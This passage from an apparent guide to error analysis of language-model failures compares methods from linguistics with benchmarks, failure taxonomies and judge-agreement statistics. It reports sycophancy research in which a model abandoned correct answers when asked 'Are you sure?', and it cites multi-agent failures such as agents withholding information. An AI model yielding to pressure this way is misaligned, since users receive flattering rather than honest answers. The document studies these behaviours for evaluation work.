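More fundamentally, the hollow category doesn't separate unsound reasoning from reasoning the model didn't write down. In the paper's example, a model asked for 15% of 240 just states that the answer is 36, as many people would. Two human annotators labelled 300 of the outputs, and all 21 of their disagreements were about whether a right answer was hollow or sound. Their agreement on the hollow category was decent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (the scale corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect), but they were agreeing only on whether the model showed enough work.

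The paper also contains two faulty reference answers. Its table of examples marks two correct answers as wrong: 150 miles for the distance a car travels at 60 mph in 2.5 hours, and 48 for the total number of marbles when Sam has 12 and John has three times as many.

To show that a right answer came from a bad method, the analyst needs a case in which the bad method would give a different result. Changing the numbers in a problem will usually show whether a model remembered the answer, and asking a multiple-choice question without the options will show whether it guessed.

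### Asking for a correction

Even when the analyst is confident that a failure is real, it may be a slip. People can usually correct their own slips, so the analyst can test a learner by returning the text and asking them to look for anything wrong. A learner who changes "two dog" to "two dogs" probably made a mistake, while one who sees nothing wrong probably made an error.

The test works less well than it seems to. A learner may apply a rule remembered from class when checking an essay but never manage to use it in conversation, and it isn't obvious whether that person has learned the rule. Pointing at a sentence also tells the learner that something is wrong with it. In the conversation about Billy's egg, the mother's query led the child to replace a grammatical sentence with "I seed him". A better test mixes the faulty sentence with correct ones and doesn't say which is which.

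Asking a model "are you sure?" has the same weakness, usually in a worse form. The question hints that the answer is wrong, and training on human approval can teach models to agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues challenged models' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. That model is very old now, and newer ones may be much steadier. But a model that stands by its right answers under pressure may also stand by its wrong ones, so its reply depends on how it responds to being doubted as well as on what it knows.

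The second answer isn't an independent attempt either, because the model can still read the first one. And if a question has only two possible answers, any change to a wrong answer produces the right one. An evaluator using this test should at least challenge the model's right answers in the same way. If the model changes 60% of its wrong answers and 55% of its right ones, the evaluator can learn almost nothing from a change.

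### Repeating and rewording the question

It is better to use *resampling*, in which an evaluator asks a model the same question many times in separate conversations. Unlike a learner, the model will have no memory of the earlier attempts.

Resampling only works if the model's choice of words is partly random. Oladri and colleagues turned this randomness off, so the model always chose the most probable next piece of text. That made sense for their comparison, but running a question again would normally give the same answer even if the error was a slip, so ten identical failures are hardly more informative than one.

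The evaluator can also reword the question, or change details that shouldn't affect its difficulty, such as the names or the order of the options. If a model always fails the original but passes nearly all the variants, it can do the task, and either something about the original throws it off or the reference answer for the original is wrong. Resampling alone would never reveal a wrong reference answer, because a correct answer would be marked wrong every time, which looks the same as a systematic error.

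*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repetition with variants. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November, has 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 families of four related questions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The strictest score, family pass⁴, counts a family only if the model gets all four questions right on each of four tries, for a total of 16 right answers.

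The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their strict scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%, so each could solve every family at least some of the time.

The drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than random slips would produce. If a model were right 97% of the time and its failures fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right in about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). At 98%, it would do so in 72%, and even the weakest of the five models did better than that. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain families, where the models fail repeatedly, though not every time. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the two largest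 kinds of error were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

Corder's distinction doesn't fit these failures very well. A model that correctly counts the mugs in a picture on three tries out of four can evidently count mugs, but if it is much less reliable at counting mugs than at answering other questions, the failures aren't just due to chance.

The scores also don't measure how often models fail easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a question as the starting point for a family only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. They chose these questions in May and June 2026, using models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Models would presumably have scored higher on a random selection of easy questions.

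### Splitting error into bias and variance

An evaluator who has resampled a set of questions can put a number on how consistent the failures are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, do this with a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

A model's *bias* is how far its average answer is from the right one, and its *variance* is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Statisticians usually estimate the two by training a model several times, but Hägele and colleagues keep one model fixed and ask it the same question repeatedly, generally at least 30 times. Their *error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and a value of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent.

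The calculation is easy to do by hand for a multiple-choice question. Write each answer as a list with a 1 for the option the model chose and a 0 for each of the others. If A is correct out of four options, the target *y* is (1, 0, 0, 0), and an answer of B is (0, 1, 0, 0). Call a single answer *f* and the average of all the answers *f̄*. Using ‖ ‖² for the sum of the squared differences between two lists, one version of the formula, for what statisticians call the Brier score, is:

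average of ‖*y* − *f*‖² = ‖*y* − *f̄*‖² + average of ‖*f̄* − *f*‖²

Suppose an evaluator samples ten answers to each of two questions whose correct answer is A. On the first question the model answers B all ten times. The average answer is (0, 1, 0, 0), the same as every individual answer, so the variance is zero and the whole error of 2 is bias. On the second question the model answers A seven times, and B, C and D once each. The average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The squared bias is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. Each wrong answer has an error of 2, so the average error is 3 × 2 ÷ 10 = 0.6, which leaves 0.48 for the variance.

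| Question | Right answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Second | 7 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |
| Both | 7 of 20 | 2.60 | 2.12 | 0.48 | 18% |

The first question is the better place to look for a gap in what the model has learned, provided the reference answer is right. Hägele and colleagues assume it is right, and a wrong reference answer would add to the bias. The failures on the second question look more like slips. The combined 18% figure describes neither question, so it is better to report questions separately where there are enough samples.

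Ten samples aren't many. A model that is right a quarter of the time will still fail ten times in a row about once in 18 attempts. The formula also doesn't distinguish repeated wrong answers from varied ones. If the three wrong answers to the second question had all been B, the variance would still be 70% of the error, although a repeated wrong answer suggests a specific confusion. The analyst should therefore look at the wrong answers as well as the percentage.

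When a model's answers vary widely across repeated attempts, it may not know the right one. Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. The model didn't know the date and was making up answers. A failure looks like a slip only if the model is usually right.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Errors were less consistent when the models reasoned for longer or took more steps. Models tend to reason for longer on hard questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were clearly less consistent, though about as accurate. In one family of models, the larger ones failed more consistently than the smaller ones on easy questions and less consistently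 on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

They wanted to know whether a powerful AI would fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, and their results favour erratic behaviour. An error analyst can draw the more modest conclusion that the longer a model's run, the less safe it is to treat one failed transcript as typical. This matters for agents because their runs are often very long.

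### When the task hides what a model can do

Even a failure that persists across repeated samples may have little to do with the ability the evaluator wanted to test. If a model always gives a probability as "3/4" and the grader accepts only "0.75", the model will fail every time even though its arithmetic is correct.

Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows, from *performance*, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), arguing that a machine may fail a human test because of limits unrelated to the ability being tested. People can also fail tests for this reason. Image classifiers sometimes give distorted pictures labels that people would never use. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed list, and when people had to choose from the classifier's labels,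 they picked the machine's label more often than chance.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether the way a language model is tested can hide what it knows. Researchers can test whether a model knows a rule of grammar by asking it which of two sentences is correct, or by checking which one it treats as more probable. The second method doesn't require the model to understand a question about grammar. Models did better on the less demanding kind of test, and the difference was largest for small models with little training. Hu and Frank took the comparison from research on children, who may fail a test because they can't follow the instructions. Today's leading models follow instructions far better than the ones in that study, so the effect is probably weaker for them on questions this simple.

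Benchmark designers can remove some of these demands in advance. For *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about pictures that people find easy, the designers filtered out ambiguous questions and verified the answers, so that a failure is more likely to come from poor perception than from misunderstanding the task. An analyst with an existing benchmark can instead repeat a failed question in an easier format, such as letting the model answer in its own words. If the model then succeeds, the original format was at least part of the problem. But an easier format can also test a weaker kind of knowledge. For example, a model that couldn't name a chemical may recognise it in a list of four.

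## Describing errors and building categories

After identifying an error, the analyst has to describe it in terms that also fit other errors, so that similar ones can go into the same category. The classification scheme determines which errors count as similar.

### Two ways to describe an error

Linguists mostly use two schemes to classify errors. A linguistic scheme sorts them by the part of the language they affect, such as spelling, vocabulary or verb tense. A surface scheme sorts them by how the learner's wording differs from the correct wording. Dulay and Burt, who created the picture test for children, set out the best-known list of surface categories with Stephen Krashen in their 1982 book *Language Two*: omission, addition, misformation (the wrong form of a word, as in "I seed him") and misordering.

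Three learner sentences show how the schemes can disagree. *Computer-Aided Error Analysis* (Dagneaux, Denness and Granger, 1998) quotes the two involving *that*, which come from essays by French speakers. *Error Tagging Systems for Learner Corpora* (Díaz-Negrillo and Fernández-Domínguez, 2006) quotes the one about baseball, which comes from a Japanese speaker.

| Learner's sentence | Correction | Linguistic category | Surface change |
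|---|---|---|---|
| It was inconceivable women would have entered universities | inconceivable *that* women | Grammar, conjunction | Omission |
| How do you think that a man reacts? | think a man reacts | Grammar, conjunction | Addition |
| I belong to two baseball team | two baseball *teams* | Grammar, noun number | Omission |

By linguistic category, the missing *that* belongs with the unnecessary *that*. By surface change, it belongs with the missing *-s*.

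Either scheme alone can hide a pattern. The French speakers left out a necessary *that* seven times as often as they added an unnecessary one, and a single count of "conjunction errors" wouldn't show this. A count of omissions would group the missing *that* with every missing plural, although the two have little in common. A linguistic scheme can also separate errors that probably reflect the same misunderstanding. "An advice" has an unnecessary article and "informations" has an unnecessary plural ending, but in both the learner has treated an uncountable noun as countable.

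The surface label also depends on the target hypothesis. One of the French speakers wrote about "university towns as Oxford". An analyst who corrects this to "such as Oxford" records an omission, while one who corrects it to "like Oxford" records a wrong word.

Some schemes combine the two kinds of description. In the Cambridge Learner Corpus, a commercial collection of learners' writing, many error codes combine a letter for the surface change with a letter for the word class. UA, for example, means an unnecessary pronoun. An analyst can then count all the unnecessary words, all the pronoun errors, or only the unnecessary pronouns.

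### Definitions that other people can apply

Dagneaux and colleagues at the University of Louvain thought that the error analysts of the 1970s had often used poor categories. Analysts rarely defined terms such as "grammatical error" and "lexical error", so a reader couldn't tell which of the two included a wrong preposition. Many typologies also mixed description with explanation. Dagneaux and colleagues cite Phil Scholfield's criticism of a list made up of spelling errors, grammatical errors, vocabulary errors and errors caused by the first language. The first three categories describe what is wrong, while the fourth explains why. A French speaker's spelling error can come from French and so fit two categories, but the analyst can choose only one.

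Their remedy was an error-tagged corpus, in which every error has a code and a correction. First, a native English speaker corrects the text. Then an analyst, ideally one who shares the learners' first language, chooses a code for each error from a manual. The codes are hierarchical. GVT, for example, stands for grammar, verb, tense. The Louvain group decided against codes for the source of an error because assigning them was too subjective. They made one exception, for "false friends", as when a French speaker writes *actually* to mean "currently" because of the French *actuellement*. This code is still a subdivision of a descriptive category, vocabulary errors in single words.

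Researchers tagged 150,000 words by French-speaking students of English and found 9,548 errors, a third of them grammatical. Using the error codes, they found that auxiliaries such as *can* and *must* accounted for 41% of the verb errors, and that *can* caused the most trouble. They could then retrieve every *can* in the corpus, right or wrong, to see what the students did and didn't know. Tagging the whole corpus also turned up errors that nobody would have searched for. Textbooks warn students about writing *as* instead of *like*, but *as* instead of *such as* was much more common.

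Clear definitions don't settle every case. "An advice" could be an article error or an error about countable nouns, and Dagneaux and colleagues consider both defensible. Their solution is for the manual to choose one, so that everyone codes it the same way. This may sound like bookkeeping, but it can change the findings. Countability errors fell only from 83 in the intermediate students' essays to 70 in the advanced students' essays, the smallest improvement in any of the 20 categories, and the Louvain teachers concluded that they should spend more time on them. If the annotators had coded 15 of those 70 as article errors, the improvement would have doubled, from 16% to 34%. (A fall from 83 to 70 is also small enough that it could be chance.)

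Agreement is easier within one project than across the field. The main tagging systems that Díaz-Negrillo and Fernández-Domínguez reviewed in 2006 had between 31 and 100 codes, and research groups were still designing their own. Fitzpatrick and Seegmiller rejected codes altogether. They argued that annotators who use a fixed list are restricted to the errors on it and tempted to force other errors into categories that don't fit. They recorded only corrections, such as *are* for *is*. This avoids bad categories, but an analyst must still classify the corrections to count errors by kind.

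### How ErrorMap builds its categories

Developers of failure taxonomies for language models often try to avoid this problem by deriving the categories from the failures themselves. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) automate the whole process in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*. In their method, ErrorMap, a judge model reads each failure, names it and groups the names. In one of their examples, someone asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what Tasmar, a drug for Parkinson's disease, contains. The reference answer lists the active ingredient, tolcapone, and 13 inactive ones. GPT-4o named tolcapone, then described what the drug does and its side effects.

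1. *Criteria.* The judge receives the question, the failed answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers by other models. It lists what a correct answer needs and checks the failed answer against each item, quoting evidence. GPT-4o met the first criterion, naming the active ingredient, and failed the second, listing the inactive ones.
2. *First major error.* The judge picks the first major error that led to the wrong answer, summarises it and gives it a short label in its own words. Here the label was "Omission of Required Ingredient List".
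3. *Grouping.* A model receives the labels in batches of 500, with the number of times each occurs, and proposes up to 25 categories. It revises them as it sees further batches and then reviews the final list.
4. *Assignment.* The model assigns each label to one category. The Tasmar label would go under "Missing Required Element". The model can then repeat the grouping inside each category to make subcategories.

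The second step passes on only the short label. The model that assigns the category doesn't reread the answer, so a misleading label can put a failure in the wrong category even if the summary was accurate.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues look for the first major error because later steps often go wrong as a result of it. But an early flaw may have no effect. In another of their examples, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had to find all the positive whole numbers with *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = 2001. The solutions are 10, 10 and 1 in any of three orders. The model tried 12, 11 and 10 as the largest number but not 9. This left a gap in the proof but did not affect the answer, because 9 gives no solutions. The answer was wrong because it gave only one of the three orders, although the model had found all three in its working. The judge's label, "Incomplete solution set", and its summary cover both problems,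 though a developer would probably need to fix them in different ways.

ErrorMap also takes the opposite approach to the Louvain group on sources. It instructs the judge to describe "model thinking", such as a failure to recognise some fact, rather than execution, such as choosing the wrong answer, and to replace the label "Wrong multiple choice selection" with an underlying error such as "Misinterpretation of concept". But the judge sees only the model's output, so when a model picks the wrong option without giving a reason, the judge has to replace an accurate label with a guess.

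The paper's examples show how such guesses can go wrong. One question quotes a 1931 speech by Stalin about Russia's repeated defeats and asks which later foreign policy decision it best supports. The reference answer is the creation of the Warsaw Pact. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 discussed the Warsaw Pact as option J, rejected it, and chose the launch of Sputnik. The judge wrote that the model never mentioned the Warsaw Pact, and took this as a sign that it had missed the point about security.

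In a geometry example, the judge attributes a wrong count of 166 to the formula for the maximum number of regions nine planes can create. That formula gives 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130, so using it in the wrong place can't fully explain the answer. Both diagnoses are fluent and specific, and most readers would probably accept them without checking.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe ErrorMap as a way to chart the sources of failure, but elsewhere they are more careful. They write that correct answers from other models help the judge compare outputs "rather than diagnose root causes", and acknowledge that an output reveals only part of what happens inside a model. They also accept that one failure can fit several categories. A model that says mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome has made a factual error, but may also have confused the roles of two molecules.

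### ErrorAtlas

To make a general taxonomy, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran ErrorMap on results from 83 models and 35 datasets, including tests of mathematics, medicine, programming and tool use. They sampled about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, 7,049 in total. The resulting taxonomy, ErrorAtlas, has 17 main categories. In the paper's detailed figures, the largest are Missing Required Element (15.6%), Specification Misinterpretation (11.5%), Logical Reasoning Error (9.1%), Incorrect Identification (9.0%) and Computation Error (8.5%). Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers have paid too little attention to missing elements, given how common they are.

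That conclusion depends heavily on the mix of datasets. On three difficult benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics, logical errors made up 35% of the failures and missing elements only 8%. It may also depend on how the percentages were calculated. Those three benchmarks account for 947 logical errors, which would be 13% of 7,049 even if no other dataset had any. If both counts come from the same sample, the 9.1% can't be a simple share of all failures. It could be an average across datasets, which would give a small dataset as much weight as a large one. That would also explain why logical errors come first in another of the paper's lists, which is supposedly in order of prevalence.

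The instructions for building the taxonomy call for categories that don't overlap, but the subcategories show that some do. When a model reasons correctly and then picks the wrong option, the error could belong under Answer Selection Error, which has a subcategory for this, or under Missing Required Element, which contains "Answer-Choice Mapping Failure". Inappropriate Refusal, which ErrorAtlas defines as refusing without good reason, also includes the opposite error, failing to refuse a request that the model should have refused. Someone who read only the main category's name and percentage would assume that all of these errors came from too much caution.

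### What the 92% accuracy figure means

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that ErrorAtlas assigns errors to categories with 92% accuracy. To measure this, they showed a second judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, errors that each came with two categories, the one ErrorMap had assigned and one picked at random from the rest of the taxonomy. The accuracy figure is how often the judge chose the assigned category.

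Guessing would give 50%, so the assigned categories are clearly related to the errors. But the judge rarely has to choose between categories that someone could really confuse, because most random alternatives are easy to reject. For example, if a model has multiplied two numbers wrongly, the alternative to Computation Error might be Inappropriate Refusal.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that for every failure, three of the 17 categories look equally plausible and only one of them is right. If ErrorMap picked one of the three at random, it would be right a third of the time. In the test, the alternative is one of the 16 other categories. Fourteen of these clearly don't fit, so the judge would choose ErrorMap's category. With the other two, the judge would have to guess and would choose ErrorMap's category half the time. The expected score is

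14/16 + ½ × 2/16 = 94%

A method that was wrong two-thirds of the time could therefore score slightly higher than ErrorMap did. ErrorMap may well be much better than that, but this test can't show it. A more informative test would let the judge choose from all 17 categories, or would offer the next-best-fitting category as the alternative. Even a perfect score on those tests would only mean that the category fits the judge's description of the failure, not that it identifies the cause.

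In another check, the second judge read the first judge's analysis of each failure and accepted 91% of the analyses as correct. The paper points out that checking an explanation is easier than producing one, which is usually true. But an explanation can be plausible and wrong, like the one about the Warsaw Pact, and a judge that tends to accept plausible explanations will accept a high percentage of them.

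A simpler check was the most revealing. The first judge was run again on the same failures with reworded instructions, and 100 pairs of labels were compared by hand. In 45 pairs, the labels shared an idea but one was more complete, and in 30 they differed mainly in how specific they were. In the other 25, they named different errors, so at least one label in each pair must be wrong or incomplete.

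Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also rebuilt the taxonomy twice. With reworded instructions and a larger sample, they found matches for 15 of the 17 categories, though some of the matches are generous. For example, they count "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error" as equivalent to "Naming/Symbol Error". With a smaller judge model and half the original sample, they matched only nine categories, and the new taxonomy had no category for factual errors. The common categories mostly reappeared, but a missing category in a taxonomy of this kind may just mean the sample was small or the judge was weak.

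### How human readers built MAST

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) relied on people to find the categories. They studied systems in which several agents work together, often in roles like those in a company. In ChatDev, for example, agents act as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester to write software.

Six experts read 150 transcripts from five such systems. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers start without a list of categories. In the first stage, *open coding*, they labeled each kind of failure they noticed. They compared new cases with earlier ones, revised the labels, and continued until further transcripts produced no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then separately applied the draft definitions to five transcripts at a time, discussed their disagreements, and merged, split or rewrote categories.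 After three rounds they agreed closely. A judge model then used the finished taxonomy, called MAST, to label 1,642 transcripts.

This was careful work, but the transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines and each expert spent a little over 20 hours on the first stage. Each transcript had one reader, who had about 50 minutes to read it, or one second for every five lines. The experts must have skimmed or searched much of the text, so they were more likely to notice obvious failures, such as an agent repeating itself, than a small wrong assumption early in the run.

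MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups:

- *System design issues* are disobeying the task specification, disobeying a role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history and not recognising when to stop.
- *Inter-agent misalignment* covers restarting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and acting against one's own reasoning.
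- *Task verification* covers stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, and checking incorrectly.

Repeating steps is the most common mode, at 15.7%. A transcript can have several modes, whereas ErrorMap allows only one category per failure. The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the labels rather than of the runs. Agents may therefore have repeated steps in more than 15.7% of the runs.

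### Descriptions and causes in the same list

Scholfield's objection applies to both taxonomies because some of their categories describe what a reader can see in the output or transcript, while others describe what produced it.

| Category | Taxonomy | Definition, shortened | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing Required Element | ErrorAtlas | Leaves out required content | Surface description |
| Output Formatting Error | ErrorAtlas | Breaks formatting rules | Surface description |
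| Specification Misinterpretation | ErrorAtlas | Misunderstands what the task requires | Claim about source |
| Step repetition | MAST | Repeats completed steps unnecessarily | Surface description |
| Premature termination | MAST | Ends before meeting the objectives | Surface description |
| Unaware of termination conditions | MAST | Doesn't recognise or understand when to stop | Claim about source |

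The two largest categories in ErrorAtlas, missing elements and misinterpreted specifications, are of different types, and a single failure can easily belong to both. For example, GPT-4o's answer about Tasmar leaves out the inactive ingredients. The model may have misinterpreted the question as asking what the drug is, or it may have understood the question but not known the ingredients. Because ErrorMap assigns each failure to only one category, an increase in "missing elements" could mean that models are leaving out more or that the judge is attributing fewer omissions to misunderstanding.

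A category's name doesn't always show whether it describes an error or makes a claim about its source, so an analyst has to look at the evidence that annotators used. For example, a "logical reasoning error" is a description if the transcript contains an invalid step, but a claim about the source if the judge inferred bad logic from a wrong answer.

MAST's group headings also attribute errors to causes. Cemri and colleagues put repeated steps under "system design issues", but a weak model might repeat itself in a well-designed system. They acknowledge that agents can disobey a specification because of the system's design, an unclear request from the user or the limits of the model. When they asked ChatDev for a Wordle game that chose a random new word each day without using a fixed list, it still wrote a program with a fixed list. They blame the system's design, but the transcript alone can't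 rule out the model's limits as the cause. They also changed some designs and measured the effect, which is much better evidence.

Cemri and colleagues note that similar behaviour can have different causes. If an agent lacks information, another agent may have withheld it, or the first may have ignored it or lost it from its history. They argue that this is why MAST needs such detailed categories. They have a point, because a transcript of the agents' messages often shows whether anyone sent the information. But more than one category can still apply to the same failure. In one run, a phone agent didn't tell its supervisor what kind of username an app required, the supervisor didn't ask, and the login failed repeatedly. Cemri and colleagues present this as information withholding, but it also fits "fail to ask for clarification". Applying both labels is reasonable, but doesn't show which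 agent's behaviour a developer should change.

Similar causes can also produce opposite behaviour. An agent that doesn't know when a task is finished might stop too early or carry on too long. MAST puts stopping too early under task verification and not knowing when to stop under system design, so a developer who looks at one group at a time could miss the connection. Similarly, a linguist who counts article and plural errors separately could miss the connection between "an advice" and "informations".

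A second axis can help, as it did for the linguists, but only if each axis uses a single criterion. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) organises a survey of research along two axes. The first is the type of reasoning, which can be informal (such as everyday and social judgments), formal (such as logic, mathematics and code) or embodied (involving the physical world). The second is the type of failure. *Fundamental* failures come from how models are built and affect many tasks, *application-specific* failures affect a particular domain, and *robustness* failures appear when small changes to a question change the result.

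The reasoning axis is fairly clear, but the failure axis combines a claim about the source, a description of scope and a pattern across repeated tests, and one failure can have all three. The survey classifies models' sensitivity to the order of information as both a fundamental failure and a robustness problem, and failures to reason about other people's beliefs as both application-specific and a robustness problem. This overlap does little harm in a survey, which aims to help readers find research on a topic. It would be a serious problem in a count of failures, because the totals would depend on which correct label an annotator chose.

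According to Díaz-Negrillo and Fernández-Domínguez, the designers of Falko, a corpus of essays by learners of German, intended to record the identification, description and explanation of each error in separate layers outside the text. An annotator could then change the explanation without changing the description, or add a second explanation beside the first.

Evaluators can do the same with two columns in a spreadsheet, one for the description and one for the source. For the equation with three solutions, the description would be "the final line gives one of the three orders found in the working". The source might be "unknown; may have treated the three orders as one solution". Another evaluator can check the description in a minute by reading the transcript. They could check the suggested source by asking the model the question again and telling it to list every order separately.

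## Checking whether different judges assign the same category

The percentages in a failure taxonomy are of little use if another analyst, using the same definitions, would have put many of the failures in different categories. Analysts check this by having at least two people, or a person and a judge model, label the same failures separately, and then comparing the labels.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two judges agree, but it can be very misleading for rare categories. If two judges each apply a label to 5% of failures at random, they will still agree about 90% of the time (0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905), almost always because neither used the label. In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that corrects for this, now known as Cohen's kappa:

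κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used the label as often as they really did, but on random cases. Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tried to measure one kind of failure in language models and found that the result depended mostly on how the judge model made its judgments. Twelve models answered school mathematics problems in eleven languages, producing 2,316 graded records, of which 1,546 were failures. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, checked for what Beesetty calls *Compositional Collapse*, where a model identifies a necessary part of the problem but later drops or misuses it. For example, a model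 might calculate how many apples are rotten and then fail to subtract them.

Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models, according to the judge's labels. Beesetty then asked native speakers of the eleven languages to review 179 of the transcripts. They marked 142 of the answers wrong, and for each one they said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They didn't see the name of the category or the judge's verdict.

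| | Reviewer: Collapse | Reviewer: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: not Collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142 transcripts, so *p*ₒ is 0.507. The judge applied the label to 66.2% of them and the reviewers to 36.6%. By chance, both would apply it to 0.662 × 0.366 = 24.2% of the transcripts, and neither would apply it to 0.338 × 0.634 = 21.4%. Adding these before rounding gives a *p*ₑ of 0.457, and

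κ = (0.5070 − 0.4567) / (1 − 0.4567) = 0.093

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 72 transcripts, when chance alone would have given about 65. Agreement was low partly because the judge used the Collapse label much more often than the reviewers did. Even if it had applied the label to all 52 of the reviewers' Collapse cases, kappa would have reached only 0.46.

The reviewers had no trouble reading the transcripts. In 174 of 178 cases, they agreed with the judge on whether the final answer was right (kappa = 0.932). All four disagreements involved text that had been cut off.

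### Failures that fit two categories

The judge looked for evidence of each category separately. Besides Collapse, the main category was *Reasoning Drift*, where the early steps are right but an error in a later one spoils the rest. Half of the failures (775 of 1,546) had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift. That isn't surprising, because a model that drops a necessary quantity halfway through has also gone wrong at a later step.

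To give each failure a single label, a program checked the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. It checked Collapse first, which gave Collapse 76.4% of the failures. When Beesetty tried the other orders, Collapse's share fell as low as 26.4%. The 50-point difference is almost exactly the share of failures that fit both Collapse and Drift. Checking Drift first made Drift the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5, which was also the judge. Beesetty couldn't tell whether its failures were clearer or whether it judged its own work more decisively.

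The order also affects comparisons between models. With Collapse first, Collapse accounts for 66% of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures and 63% of Claude Sonnet 5's. With Drift first, its share falls to about 36% for Haiku and 52% for Sonnet, so a developer could draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence about which model is more prone to Collapse.

Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse was the dominant failure and instead reported the share of failures with any evidence of it, which doesn't depend on the order. Every taxonomy that allows only one category per failure needs a rule for choosing when two fit. ErrorMap takes the first major error. Such a rule can make the labels more consistent, but the percentages will still partly depend on the rule.

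### Is the category at fault, or the judge?

A kappa of 0.093 could mean that nobody can apply the category consistently, or only that this judge applied it differently from people. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 transcripts without seeing the first reviewer's labels. The second reviewers marked 21 as unclear, which left 121 to compare.

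| Pair | Transcripts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First and second reviewers | 121 | 0.659 |
| First reviewers and judge | 121 | 0.074 |
| Second reviewers and judge | 121 | 0.094 |
| First reviewers and judge with reviewers' instructions | 106 | 0.537 |
| Second reviewers and judge with reviewers' instructions | 106 | 0.636 |
| Judge with original and with reviewers' instructions | 106 | 0.197 |

The two sets of reviewers agreed fairly well with each other and hardly at all with the judge, so people can apply the category. Dropping the unclear cases raises the reviewers' kappa, but if all 21 count as Collapse, it falls only to 0.467, still far above the judge's.

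Beesetty then gave the same judge model the instructions that the reviewers had used. Its agreement with the second reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the same transcripts. The model's new labels matched the second reviewers' labels much better than they matched its own earlier ones.

The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. The original definition covered a part of the problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the reviewers' definition covered only a part it had noticed. The original instructions also told the judge to look for every kind of failure in every transcript, which may have encouraged it to find something. They gave no example and told the judge to rely on the reference answer. Beesetty changed all four at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered.

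The 0.636 is close to the 0.659 between the reviewers, but the two figures cover different sets of transcripts. The judge marked 15 of the 121 as unclear, and if these were the hard ones, the reviewers' agreement on the remaining 106 was probably higher than 0.659. The reviewers and the judge also saw the same example, so they may all have learned the same narrow idea of Collapse from it.

Comparing the first judge with a second model would not have revealed the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the original instructions, had a kappa of 0.333 with the first judge but no more than 0.090 with either set of reviewers. Evaluators often check one judge model against another, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did for ErrorAtlas, but two models can agree because they received the same poor instructions.

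### A mistranslation that looked like a model failure

The judge found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers did. Beesetty split the results by language and then by group of problems, and found that most of the excess came from two versions of one problem about dogs and puppies. Without those two versions, the ratio was 1.17.

In the English original, the question is what percentage of the puppies have spots, and Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". In one version, Ibrahim has 702 of the 900 puppies, and 99 of the others have spots, so the answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots". A model given only the translation has no reason to count Ibrahim's puppies as spotted, so it will answer 99 out of 900, or 11%. None of the twelve models got the reference answer in either language.

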